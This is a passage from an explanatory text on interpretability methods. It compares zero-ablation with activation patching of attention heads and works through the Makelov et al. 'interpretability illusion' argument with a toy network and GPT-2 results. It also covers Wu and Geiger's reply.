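Zheng and Shi warn against interpreting their regression as a literal linear factorisation of the model's internals. The regression predicts one output score when particular groups of heads are removed, and it would not describe an activation like the one in the calendar study.

The size of the effect depended considerably on the type of intervention. Zheng and Shi usually set the heads' outputs to zero, which may create unfamiliar activations. Zeroing the 80 strongest heads from the mixed search recovered, on average, 146 per cent of the loss caused by the misleading sentence, so the model's output favoured the correct answer more strongly than it had without that sentence. Zeroing 80 random heads made the result slightly worse.

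In a gentler test on 100 prompts, Zheng and Shi replaced the heads' outputs at the last token with those from a prompt without the misleading sentence. This recovered 60.4 per cent of the loss, compared with 6.5 per cent for heads that their searches rarely selected. The selected heads seem to carry the influence of the misleading sentence, but the 146 per cent from setting their outputs to zero is a poor estimate of how much. The two tests are not exactly comparable, because setting outputs to zero affected every token and the replacement affected only the last.

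### A replacement that works for the wrong reason

Replacement can produce exactly the predicted output and still identify the wrong part of an activation. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a small network that turns a number x into the activation (x, 0, x) and then computes the output

0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x.

The signal passes through h₃. h₁ varies with x but doesn't affect the output. h₂ could affect the output but is always 0.

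For a direction v of length 1, replacement changes only the component along v:

h(x) + (v·h(x′) − v·h(x)) v.

With x = 1, x′ = 5 and v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), so the replacement adds (2, 2, 0) to the first and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if h₃ had been replaced, even though v has no h₃ component. The variation in h₁ has pushed h₂ to a value that it never takes on real inputs.

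A transformer's MLPs can have many such directions. In the smallest GPT-2, an MLP computes 3,072 numbers and then maps them to 768. Activations can therefore vary along at least 2,304 dimensions without affecting the MLP's output.

Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction of this kind using sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", where the model should continue with "Mary". They used distributed alignment search, which finds directions by gradient descent, to look for one that would make the model behave as if the two names had appeared in the opposite order. The table shows the average reduction in the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100 per cent means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

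| What is replaced at layer 8 | In the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three replacements worked. In the MLP, removing the part of the direction that cannot influence the output eliminated most of the effect. Replacing the whole MLP activation slightly increased the preference for the correct name. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the replacement along the full direction activated a normally dormant pathway through the MLP. They even found a more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

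### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), the developers of distributed alignment search, disagreed with this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that such results reflect the geometry of representations and that the test for an illusion can reject correct directions. In the small network, the direction (0, 0, 1) picks out h₃, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). With this vector, the replacement gives 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20 per cent of the effect remains.

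However, this calculation keeps the vector at its original length of about 0.45, while the replacement formula assumes a length of 1. Rescaling the vector to length 1 gives the activation (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of exactly 5, although Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to increase the loss. The misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also gives 5 after the same steps, because its connected part lies along the same line. The test therefore cannot distinguish a correct direction from a misleading one in a network with a single output. GPT-2's MLP has 768 outputs, so this particular problem does not arise there.

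Unfamiliar activations don't settle the matter either. Replacing h₃ alone gives (1, 0, 5), which no real input produces, but the replacement is harmless because h₁ doesn't affect the output. Makelov and colleagues also acknowledge that rotating the small network's axes would swap the roles of the correct and misleading directions. They consider the distinction more meaningful in GPT-2, where such a rotation would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream.

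Wu and colleagues make a stronger case about the experiments. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they regard as finding nothing. The percentages in the table can also exaggerate an effect. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference falls by about half but the answer doesn't change. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often contribute to an answer, so three effects of this size could reverse it.

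Makelov and colleagues also made a larger GPT-2 place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, again using directions that depended on their disconnected parts. But they fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may simply make the model return one memorised answer, and argue that directions should be tested on facts not used to find them.

The two groups agree on where GPT-2 represents the order of the names. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and changed the answer as predicted in about 70 per cent of cases when they intervened on the residual stream at layer 8, but in only 4 per cent when they intervened on the MLP. As a precaution that follows from both papers, researchers can also replace the whole activation of the same component. If replacing a single direction changes the output but replacing the whole activation does not, the effect may depend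 on a combination of values that never occurs.

Components computed as averages avoid one version of this problem. An entry that is the same for every input, such as h₂ in the small network, belongs entirely to μ and is zero in every main effect and interaction. Steering with the averages from the calendar study therefore cannot switch on such an entry, although steering with a direction chosen for its effect on the output can. Steering with averages can still switch on a unit like ReLU(x − y), which stays at zero on real texts even though x and y both vary.
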